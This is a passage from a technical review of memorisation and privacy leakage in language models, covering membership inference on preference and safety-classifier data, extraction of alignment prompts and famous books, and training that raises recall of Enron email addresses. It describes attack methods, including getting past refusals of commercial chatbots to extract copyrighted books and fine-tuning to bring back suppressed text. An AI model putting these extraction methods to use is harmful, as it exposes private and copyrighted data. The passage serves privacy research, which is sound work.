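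| How the examples entered training | Model | Lines of code memorised (%) | File paths reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6 | 50 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 2B | 18.2 | 0.6 |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 7B | 19.5 | 0.6 |

For lines of code, direct preference learning led to about as much memorisation as ordinary fine-tuning, while putting the same examples through a reward model led to almost none. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods were tested on different language models. Model size probably does not explain the difference, since Pappu and colleagues also found little memorisation through a reward model in tests with the much larger Gemini Pro. One of those tests used a public collection of preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers,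 which is closer to hardening data than code is.

Direct preference learning does not always expose its data. The model trained this way memorised only 0.6 per cent of the file paths, close to the zero for the reward model, even though ordinary fine-tuning made the model reproduce half of them.

Pappu and colleagues used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO has the same squared loss as CAPO, the hardening method from Xhonneux and colleagues, but does not perturb the embeddings. The Gemma 2B result from Pappu and colleagues is therefore a useful baseline for CAPO. One major difference is that CAPO always rewards a refusal, so reproducing the preferred answer would reveal nothing about a particular record. Only the prompt and the harmful answer could leak.

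Reinforcement learning protects prompts less completely, because the model sees them directly. When Pappu and colleagues used the programs only as prompts, the model memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of them after 70 passes. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model raised this share, and a learning rate ten times higher nearly doubled it.

Reinforcement learning also does not reliably erase what a model memorised in earlier fine-tuning. One model had memorised 319 lines of code, and between 43 and 47 per cent of them remained memorised after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model reproduced 54.8 per cent of the file paths. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty left this rate unchanged, but with a weak penalty it cut the rate to 12.6 per cent. Hardening methods that use a similar penalty to preserve ordinary behaviour could also preserve memorised examples.

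### What reward models memorise

A reward model can still memorise preference pairs that the language model is not trained on directly. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of two preference datasets. Each pair was used to train 20 models and withheld from the other five. They defined a pair's memorisation as the average probability that models trained on it gave to the human's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. LiRA uses a similar comparison, but Verhoeven and colleagues did not test a privacy attack.

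The reward models most strongly memorised the pairs for which people had a clear preference. A pair that is easy for a person can still be hard for a model, so this does not necessarily contradict the idea that hard examples leak more. When people's preferences were stronger, the reward models did better on pairs they had trained on but hardly any better on unseen ones. For one dataset, the training loss also depended on the strength of the preference, which may have contributed to this pattern.

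Reward models had to memorise refusals more than compliant answers, because they readily learned that people tend to prefer answers that do what the user asked, and then had to memorise many of the cases where people preferred a refusal. This could make refusal pairs easier to detect for an attacker with access to the reward model. But these datasets contain general conversations, in which refusals are often unhelpful. In hardening data, the refusal is always the better answer, so a model could learn to prefer refusals without memorising individual cases.

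The reward models learned something about how researchers had built the datasets, as well as about the quality of answers. In one dataset, they learned to recognise the styles of the 21 chatbots that had written the answers. In the other, they memorised more from a group of less educated participants, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Only five models were trained without any given pair, so estimates for single pairs are noisy.

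### Recovering alignment prompts

An attacker who has no candidate records can try to make a model produce them. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave an open model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then wrote a user's message and often an answer. Developers usually introduce this formatting after pretraining, so the model associates it with alignment data. The attack needs full control over the model's input, which people have with open models but normally lack with commercial chatbots.

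The researchers generated a million texts from OLMo 2 13B, whose developers published its 939,000 fine-tuning examples. They used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning, to find the fine-tuning example closest to each generated text, and counted a similarity score above 0.95 as memorisation. In one match, the model reproduced a multiplication problem and its explanation but changed some of the multiple-choice options. The match scored 0.986 on meaning but about 0.70 on a comparison of characters, below the usual cut-off of 0.9.

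Barbero and colleagues found almost no memorisation with character matching, which they estimate missed at least nine tenths of what they could extract. They present their results mainly as distributions of similarity scores instead of a single extraction rate. Some examples were much easier to extract than others, particularly those with many variants in the fine-tuning data or similar texts in earlier training.

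A high similarity score is weaker evidence of memorisation than the control-model test that Pappu and colleagues used. Mathematics problems often follow templates, so a model that had learned a template could write a close match to an example it was never trained on. Comparing the generated texts with examples from the same sources that were left out of training would show how often this happens.

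OLMo 2 7B, trained on about 930,000 of the extracted texts, still performed about as well on most benchmarks as it did when trained on the original data. It was worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50 per cent instead of 66. A competitor could therefore gain much of the value of a dataset without recovering it word for word.

Barbero and colleagues include safety examples in their definition of alignment data, but their main measurements combine all kinds of data, so they do not show how much safety data leaked or whether refusal examples are easier to extract than mathematics problems.

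They also extracted questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO to solve mathematics problems, and some matched the training data word for word. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of many training questions, in some cases from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, even though it rewards the model for its answers and not for writing questions. Similar unseen questions may also have become more probable, so some of the increase may not be memorisation. Hardening losses also act on the model's answers, so the prompts used for hardening could leak as a side effect.

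### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Many hardening methods train only low-rank adapters and leave the original weights fixed. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, found that this can greatly reduce leakage.

The attack compares a fine-tuned model with the original, but only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top-ranked token is wrong. Fine-tuning raises the raw score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push is therefore nine times as strong when p is 0.1 as when it is 0.9, and it can leave a detectable increase even when the model still ranks another token higher. The attack divides the sum of the increases in log-probability at these positions by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the model trained on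 the text.

They fine-tuned models for three passes on 10,000 short texts from XSum, a collection of news articles, and left another 10,000 out of training for comparison. The table gives the percentage of training texts that the attack detected at two false positive rates.

| Model | Training | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | All weights | 82.6 | 33.1 |
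| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Adapters | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | All weights | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Adapters | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | All weights | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Adapters | 17.6 | 4.3 |

For the smallest model, the drop from 82.6 to 1.5 per cent leaves the attack barely better than guessing, which would detect 1 per cent. The protection weakens as models grow, and it also depends on the data. On another news collection, the same attack detected 46.7 per cent of the training texts of a Llama 2 model with adapters. Some of the benefit may come from adapters learning less from the texts.

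Adapters should therefore reduce the leakage of hardening data, but developers cannot rely on them to prevent it. Feng and colleagues trained all their models with adapters and still reached an AUC of 0.93 against DPO. CAT and circuit breakers also use adapters, while Safe Unlearning updates every weight and so could leak more.

An auditor would have to adapt the attack of Ilić and colleagues for hardened models. For harmful answers, an unusually low ratio would indicate membership in the training data.

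### Safety classifiers

Developers can also defend against jailbreaks with a separate classifier that checks messages before they reach the language model. This leaves the language model, and therefore what it has memorised, unchanged. But the classifier has its own training data, which may include real conversations with people in distress.

Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, tested whether such classifiers leak. They fine-tuned three Llama models and one Gemma model, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to label text as safe or unsafe. The attacker sees the probability that a classifier gives to each label and compares it with a reference classifier trained on different examples:

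score = log(target's probability for the true label) − log(reference's probability for the true label)

This is a simple version of LiRA with one reference model. Their main innovation was to focus on ambiguous examples. They trained a third classifier on separate data, used it to rank the candidate examples, and kept the 20 from each label for which it had the least confidence in the correct answer. If the target is confident about one of these examples, it has probably memorised it, because a model that had not seen the example would probably be less confident.

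The table shows the AUC of the attack before this selection, as a range across the four models.

| Training data | Adapters | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 0.54–0.66 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks and safe conversations | 0.57–0.59 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Several conversations per user, including emotional support | 0.53–0.66 | 0.53–0.61 |
| All of these together | 0.56–0.62 | 0.65–0.74 |

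The attack was weak against classifiers trained on jailbreaks, but the dataset's design may explain this. Its unsafe conversations came from a jailbreak collection and its safe ones from ordinary chatbot use. A classifier could learn to separate the two sources by style, with little need to memorise individual conversations. The task would be harder if a developer collected both kinds from the same users.

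Selecting ambiguous examples made the attack stronger. With adapters, the AUC rose by 0.12 to 0.16 for safe examples and by 0.04 to 0.08 for unsafe ones. With full fine-tuning, it rose by 0.02 to 0.13 for safe examples and by 0.08 to 0.18 for unsafe ones. Content that people judge differently was among the most exposed, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.73 for controversial topics. Some categories with clearer definitions, such as financial crime, were closer to chance. Adapters therefore seem to protect typical examples better than ambiguous ones. The size of the adapters made little difference. Increasing the rank from 16 to 128 raised the AUC against one classifier only from 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.91 for full fine-tuning.

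The small number of selected examples makes the exact figures uncertain. With 20 non-members for each label, one false alarm changes the false positive rate by 2.5 percentage points, or by 5 if the attacker considers only one label. The paper's abstract reports that, at a 5 per cent false positive rate, an attacker could recover 19 per cent of conversations flagged for distress, and presents this as a result of selecting ambiguous examples. However, the appendix gives almost the same figure, 18.9 per cent, for an attack without that selection.

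The attack also needs the classifier's probabilities. A deployed service may reveal only whether it blocked a message, which gives an attacker much less information. Hughes and colleagues tested only classifiers they had trained themselves, each on no more than 5,000 examples.

### Whether the adversarial part adds leakage

None of these experiments separates the effect of the adversarial part of hardening from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The attacks on preference data, alignment prompts and adapters all targeted models trained without adversarial perturbations. Hughes and colleagues did include jailbreaks in training, but they used a fixed collection and did not search for new inputs that would fool the classifier as it learned. That search is the step that makes image classifiers depend more on their training records.

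Isolating the effect of perturbing inputs requires two models that differ only in that step, with the same starting weights, examples and number of training steps. Xhonneux and colleagues made nearly this comparison when they tested CAPO with and without perturbations, and Sheshadri and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with ordinary refusal training. Both groups measured resistance to jailbreaks. A membership inference attack on the same pairs of models, using both clean and perturbed prompts, would measure the effect on privacy.

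The baseline results suggest that an increase in leakage from adversarial training would be much easier to see when Llama 2 is fine-tuned with adapters, where the attack detects 17.6 per cent of the training texts, than when it is fully fine-tuned. In the fully fine-tuned model, the attack already detects 99 per cent and has almost no room to improve.

### Reducing the leakage

Repetition is one of the easier causes of leakage to control. Hughes and colleagues copied training examples two or four times, as a developer with few examples of a problem might do. This raised the AUC on ambiguous examples by 0.11 and 0.14 on average. The AUC on other examples stayed between 0.50 and 0.59, so an audit of only typical examples would have missed the harm.

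Rewording the extra copies with a language model instead lowered the AUC on ambiguous examples by 0.08 to 0.10 compared with no extra copies, and still made the classifier more accurate. Rewording could suit hardening, which often repeats a small set of prompts many times. The effect might differ, though, because an adversarial method would also perturb each reworded prompt and train the model to be stable around it.

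Removing the vulnerable examples before training is less promising. Hughes and colleagues compared embeddings of ambiguous and other examples and found no significant difference that a filter could use. Adding random noise to the classifier's outputs worked better. Moderate noise lowered the AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Stronger noise lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.70 for the smallest Llama model. However, if the service drew new noise for every query, an attacker could send the same message many times and average the results.

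Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds for any attack. Its standard form works badly with DPO, as it did with the adversarial training of classifiers. Jiang and colleagues applied it to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at a weak privacy level (ε = 16, where lower values mean stronger privacy). The model favoured the answer people had preferred in only 55 per cent of test pairs, compared with 64 per cent without differential privacy, and training took six times as long.

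Their own method, PrivDPO, protects only the annotator's choice and treats the prompt and both answers as public. This needs far less noise. Reversing the choice changes the gradient of the DPO loss along a single direction, which the public text determines. The gradient is −βψv, where v is that direction and ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model disagrees with the annotator. Reversing the choice replaces ψ with ψ − 1. PrivDPO therefore randomises just this number:

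- with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), it uses ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1)
- otherwise, it uses ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1, it adds 0.58 to ψ with 73 per cent probability and otherwise subtracts 1.58. These changes cancel out on average, so the model still learns in the right direction. If the annotator had made the opposite choice, the two probabilities would be swapped. An attacker who starts with no idea which answer the annotator preferred can therefore never become more than 73 per cent sure. With this guarantee, the Qwen model favoured the preferred answer in 63.6 per cent of test pairs, compared with 64.8 per cent without privacy.

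PrivDPO suits contested judgements much better than it suits hardening. It hides which of two answers is preferred, but everyone knows that a hardening pair prefers the refusal, so this protects almost nothing. It does not hide the prompt, which may be the sensitive part. PrivDPO also begins with ordinary fine-tuning on both answers equally, to avoid revealing the preferred one. In hardening, this would train the model to give harmful answers before teaching it to refuse. The privacy guarantee also applies to only one pass through the data and weakens with each repetition. CAPO makes twenty passes, which at ε = 1 per pass would give a total of ε = 20, too weak to be useful.

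Developers can also train a model not to disclose private information, using pairs in which the preferred answer withholds a personal detail and the rejected answer reveals it. If the details are real, DPO trains the model on the text it is supposed to protect, and Feng and colleagues showed that rejected answers can be detectable too. Invented details would avoid that risk, but the training would work only if the model also learned to withhold real ones.

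## What deployed models still hold from pretraining, and what refusals hide

To tell whether hardening changes the leakage of pretraining data, we need to know how much the model leaked before, and that measurement depends heavily on the test. Membership inference against pretraining text often does little better than guessing, while extraction has recovered a few famous books almost in full.

### Why one exposure leaves little trace

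A language model's pretraining data can run to trillions of tokens, and the model typically trains on most of that text only once or a few times, whereas image classifiers usually train on the same pictures many times. One document therefore has very little influence on the language model's parameters, and training on later documents partly overwrites that influence. As a result, the model's loss on that document is only slightly lower than on a similar one it never trained on.

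*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and the order in which they were used. The model was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then trained on another 50 billion in a later stage, which Banaei and colleagues repeated with some of the text replaced. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin toss. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without these substitutions, served as the control.

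For documents that were new to the model and appeared once in training, loss fell by 0.022 per token more than it did for the paired documents left out. This makes each token about 2 per cent more probable, raising a probability of 0.500 to 0.511, for example. Loss fell more for the inserted document in 85 per cent of pairs, so the effect is clearly real. But its size varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.031 across pairs, larger than the average.

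The effect also faded. Documents inserted in the first sixth of this stage kept at most 21 per cent of their initial effect by its end.

### Membership inference on pretraining data

Even strong attacks perform poorly when the effect is this small. In a study with more than 4,000 reference models, Hayes and colleagues used LiRA against models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained for one pass over its data, with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number in a preliminary test barely helped, so a shortage of reference models doesn't explain the weak results.

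Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The attack's AUC was 0.699 against a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 against one with 1 billion, but the larger model had trained on much more text. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million documents, the larger ones leaked more.

Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Against a larger model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. At the lowest false positive rates, however, the attack sometimes identified fewer training examples after the extra passes.

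Banaei and colleagues used the institute's otherwise identical model as a reference, which is even better than what a real attacker would have. Comparing the two models' losses gave an AUC of 0.767 for documents seen once. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the attack caught only 3.8 per cent of members. If one candidate document in 500 were a member, more than 99 per cent of the documents it flagged would be false alarms. Without a reference model, the loss gave an AUC of 0.519.

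Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, were much more exposed. With a threshold set specifically for them, the attack caught 52 per cent of members. Training on a collection is also far easier to detect than training on any single document in it. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the collection 80 per cent of the time.

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some scientific papers more than once:

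| Copies in training | Average fall in loss per token | Members caught at 1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79 |

The drop in loss was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies, reaching 0.726 at 32 copies. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. About 89 per cent of the average effect of a single exposure remained, but single documents became harder to identify, with the AUC falling from 0.767 to 0.697. Post-training also changed which documents showed the strongest effects, as the correlation between the effects before and after it was only 0.32.

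In the same experiment, scientific papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable, by 0.042 per token, because the altered model had seen more papers of the same kind. This effect was nearly twice as large as that of training on the paper itself. A hardened model's loss on pretraining text could likewise change because the model has shifted towards or away from a kind of writing in general, so comparing two versions of a model also requires testing both on similar text that neither has seen.

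### Books that models have memorised

A small fall in loss is far from enough to make a passage extractable. Cooper and colleagues set the threshold at a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a 50-token suffix, which requires an average loss of at most about 0.14 on those tokens. If a model started with a loss of 2.5 per token on an ordinary passage, and each copy lowered the loss by 0.023, as in the OLMo experiment, the model would need about 100 copies to reach the threshold. This is only an illustration, because the experiment stopped at 32 copies and passages and models differ widely. But it helps explain why Hayes and colleagues could identify hundreds of training texts that they could not extract.

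Famous books are exceptions because they, or long quotations from them, appear many times online. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books by moving a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. They then calculated the share of each book's text that fell inside at least one extractable suffix.

Average rates concealed the most memorised books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel that all three models had also trained on. It shows the percentage of each book that each model could reproduce in 50-token pieces, with at least a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance per attempt.

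| Model | Harry Potter, 1% chance | Harry Potter, 50% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 1% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 43.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from only its first few words.

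Larger models generally memorised more, but size was not the only factor. Llama 1 65B memorised far less of the Harry Potter book than Llama 3.1 70B, which is only slightly larger. Among Llama models of similar size, newer ones tended to memorise more of particular books. The number of copies of a book in the training data and other training choices probably account for much of the difference.

To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one such novel, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations had even a one in a quadrillion chance of being reproduced. Guessing therefore cannot explain the high scores for the famous books.

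The test is more likely to miss memorised text. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, but nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes. Requiring an exact match also excludes copies with tiny changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages could be extracted word for word from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57 per cent when small differences were allowed. For some passages, the estimated chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near-copy was over 85 per cent. If hardening only made a model change an occasional word, an exact-match test would show a large fall in extraction even though readers could still obtain essentially the same text.

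### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Cooper and colleagues tested base models, which continue a text. Most people use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to respond to requests and often to refuse some. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly public-domain works.

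They gave each model 500 tokens from a book and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the original text. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0, when the passages share no tokens, to 1, when they use exactly the same ones.

For the base model, the median similarity was above 0.4 for five of the nine books, including a perfect 1 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It was below 0.2 for the other four, two of which were obscure and two of which were added to the library after the model's training data cutoff. For the instruction-tuned model, similarity was close to noise for all nine books.

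Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model to continue passages from 43 other books. As few as 500 examples restored much of the lost similarity for the five books that the base model had memorized. Similarity for *Alice* rose to about 0.9, and the model could not have learned its wording from the examples because they did not include *Alice*. The model had not merely become better at predicting how old books continue, because similarity stayed low for the four books that the base model had not memorized. The instruction-tuned model must have retained the text of the five books even though its ordinary answers showed almost no sign of it.

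The fine-tuning also changed the model very little. It used low-rank adapters, and only about 0.15 per cent of the weights changed by more than their original size. The largest relative changes were mostly in the early layers. The same fine-tuning had little effect on the base model, which already continued the books without it.

Some of the initial fall in similarity may come from the prompt format rather than from instruction tuning. Ma and colleagues gave the base model plain text but put the instruction-tuned model's prompts in a chat format, with separate parts for the user and the assistant. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* found that adding a chat format substantially lowered measured memorisation in every model it tested. The format cues the model to begin a reply, whereas in training the passage continued. This does not weaken the evidence that the text was still stored, because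 the fine-tuned model recited it in a chat format too.

The measure is also crude. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, and 30 tokens is shorter than the usual 50. A near-noise median for a whole book does not rule out that the model still reproduces a minority of passages, such as a few well-known pages.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 405B. They measured the share of a book's words that appeared in matching passages across 100 generated texts per excerpt. The share was up to 92 per cent for the base model and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent for the instruction-tuned model. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the instruction-tuned model reached between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent on books by other writers. They concluded that alignment hides memorised text rather than removing it.

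The direction of that result is more certain than its size. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the measure counts matches of only five words, when researchers usually require about 37. Common phrases can match by chance, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may have supplied some of the wording. Liu and colleagues removed matching phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a match from words scattered through the prompt.

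One of Liu and colleagues' own experiments supports the objection. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although it never reproduced more than 18 words in a row. The instruction-tuned Llama's scores of 10.5 to 24.5 per cent could therefore come largely from coincidental matches and borrowed wording. Cooper accepts that the longest passages were genuine extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, but disputes how much of each book Liu and colleagues recovered.

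### Suppression and removal

These experiments make more sense if one separates two conditions for a model to output a memorised passage:

chance of output = chance that the model tries to recite × chance that it recites correctly when it tries

Suppression makes a model less likely to attempt a recitation, while removing memorised text makes an attempt less likely to be correct. Suppose a base model always continues a passage when prompted and gets it right 60 per cent of the time. If later training makes it attempt the passage in only one of every 100 requests, it will output the correct text 0.6 per cent of the time, even if all the memorised text is still stored in it.

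An ordinary user can't tell whether memorized text has been suppressed or removed, and suppression may be enough to prevent accidental copying. But it gives much less protection against someone who can fine-tune the model, as the experiments with Llama show. If the text had been removed, fine-tuning on unrelated books could not bring it back.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned model's similarity scores generally remained below the base model's. This gap could mean that some text is gone or that fine-tuning did not fully restore the model's tendency to recite. The results show that much of the text survived, but they can't show that all of it did.

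### What production models reproduced

Commercial chatbots add further obstacles, including filters that check the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each book and asked the model to continue, then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

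| Model | Share of book recovered (%) | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request to continue the book. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, though the researchers sometimes got past these refusals. Claude had evidently memorized nearly the whole book, but a test that stopped at its refusal would have recorded no leakage.

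GPT-4.1's low score is much less informative about what it had memorised, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, by which point it had produced about 3,200 words of the book. The score doesn't show whether it had memorised little more than that or almost the whole book.

The results also do not support a ranking of the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text. The results do not represent books in general either, because the researchers mainly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Even so, most runs recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. Claude was the main exception, reproducing more than 94 per cent of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data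 ended, and none could continue even its opening.

### Comparing a model before and after hardening

A comparison of a model before and after hardening must therefore measure its willingness to answer separately from the text it has stored. Counting how often each version recites a book in conversation measures only the combined effect of the two. If the hardened version recites less, it may just be refusing more often.

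Researchers can measure memorised text more directly by giving both versions of the model the same passage without a chat format and calculating the probability of each token, given the true text before it. Banaei and colleagues scored their post-trained models this way. This method does not require the model to produce an answer, and it avoids a weakness of tests that check only one answer. In their work on probabilistic extraction, Hayes and colleagues found that such tests miss more memorised text in larger models and when the text was repeated more often.

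Refusal training can still distort these probabilities. In the earlier example, the original model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, so it has about a 61 per cent chance of producing the whole passage. Hardening might make the model so likely to begin with a refusal that the first token's probability drops to 0.001. If the other 49 probabilities stay the same, the chance of the whole passage falls to 0.06 per cent, below the threshold of Cooper and colleagues. The passage would no longer count as extractable, although the model still predicts everything after the first token as well as before. Reporting the probability of each token would reveal this, because real forgetting should also weaken predictions later in the passage.

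Researchers could also fine-tune the original and hardened versions on the same small set of unrelated texts, as Ma and colleagues did with the base and instruction-tuned models, and then test both on the memorised passages. If the hardened version then reproduces as much as the original, hardening mainly suppressed the text. If it still reproduces less after more fine-tuning, some of the text has probably been lost. Both versions need the fine-tuning because it could itself change how well a model retains text.

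Outsiders can rarely run these tests on commercial models, since most providers do not release the weights or the full token probabilities. They can see that a new version recites less training text than the old one, but they usually can't tell whether the text is no longer stored in the weights or is still there and produced less often.

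## How later training can make memorised text easier to elicit

Further training could make a model more likely to produce memorised text that it rarely produces, even if the new training data do not contain that text. In recent experiments, training on trivia questions led language models to disclose more real email addresses, and fine-tuning on one novelist's books led them to reproduce passages by other writers. Hardening is also further training, so it could affect the leakage of pretraining data in the same indirect way.

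### Trivia training and the Enron addresses

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) tested this with emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator released the emails during its investigation, and researchers have used them ever since. Zhang and Mireshghallah sampled 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the message headers. They also invented 100 decoy employees, each with an address made of a few letters from the name and a two-digit number, and checked that none of these addresses appeared in the emails.

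They then trained three instruction-tuned models on 1,052 short questions about obscure facts, with answers from Wikipedia. None of the questions asked for an email address. The paper describes them as free of personal information, but its example asks for a named person's birthday. Finding a stored fact about a named person is close to what the Enron test requires, so the training was harmless but not entirely unrelated to that test.

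The training used reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned 1 point if it contained the correct text, 0.1 if it did not, and nothing if it was empty. Training then made each answer more or less probable according to its advantage over the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 if half of the 16 answers are correct, and nearly 4 if it is the only correct one. The method therefore reinforces correct answers most strongly when the model rarely produces them. Many reinforcement learning methods penalise movement away from the original model, but this experiment used no such penalty.

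The researchers asked each model for the 200 addresses before and after training, using five phrasings of the question and ten samples of each. Recall is the share of people whose exact address appeared. In a separate free-recall test, the researchers named no one and asked the model to list any Enron addresses it could.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Real addresses in free recall, before | Real addresses in free recall, after | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) |
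|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0 | 16 | 86.33 | 81.20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 5 | 65 | 12.88 | 7.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 | 0.370 | 50 | 83 | 8.78 | 8.78 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, went from recalling addresses for 31 of the 200 people to recalling them for 74. The largest model had the largest increase in the number of addresses recalled, but the smallest had the largest proportional increase, from one to ten. The three models also differ in design and pretraining data, so the results do not isolate the effect of size.

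### What the controls rule out

After training, a model might give an address for anyone it is asked about and sometimes be right by luck. The decoys test for this, and recall on them stayed at zero throughout training. But their arbitrary digits made them almost impossible to guess, so a model that had become better at guessing realistic addresses would also have scored zero on the decoys while scoring higher on the real addresses. Decoys with irregular but guessable addresses, such as ones based on nicknames, would be a stricter test.

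In free recall, 82.0 per cent of the addresses DeepSeek listed were real before training and 82.2 per cent after, so the rise in real addresses did not come with a larger share of invented ones. If these percentages describe the same lists as the counts in the table, DeepSeek listed about 61 addresses before training and 101 after. Part of the rise may therefore come from writing longer lists, although longer lists at the same accuracy still expose more people.

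Fewer refusals could also raise recall, but they cannot explain the result for DeepSeek, whose refusal rate did not change. Refusals fell by about five percentage points for each Qwen model, but recall rose by much more than that would suggest. Qwen3-8B answered 19 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent, while its recall rose tenfold. Fewer refusals could account for such a rise only if the model had mostly been refusing questions about the people whose addresses it had memorised.

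The refusal count relied on phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed other ways of declining to answer. The reward also encouraged guessing, because a wrong answer earned the same 0.1 points as admitting ignorance. A correct answer earned full marks wherever it appeared in a response of up to 512 tokens, so the model could have learned to list several answers. Listing several addresses would raise recall on the Enron questions without making the true address more probable as a first choice. Comparing the probability of each true address before and after training would distinguish between these explanations.

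Zhang and Mireshghallah also checked whether training had damaged the models' general ability. On 60 multiple-choice questions about geography, history and biology, Qwen3-8B scored between 78 and 89 per cent throughout, with no lasting decline. A developer who tested only general ability and refusals before releasing such a model could easily miss the extra leakage.

The figures probably overstate the typical effect, because the researchers reported the version of each model with the highest recall. They tested each model every 15 training steps, so they had up to about 65 versions to choose from. They also tried several learning rates for each model and reported only the run at the best one. Chance could explain much of a rise from one address to ten, but hardly a rise from 31 to 74.

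### Cues in the prompt

A test for memorised personal data can also go wrong if the question helps the model guess the answer. Someone who knows a person's name and employer can often work out the email address without having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such guessing explains most reported leaks of personal data. They measure how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

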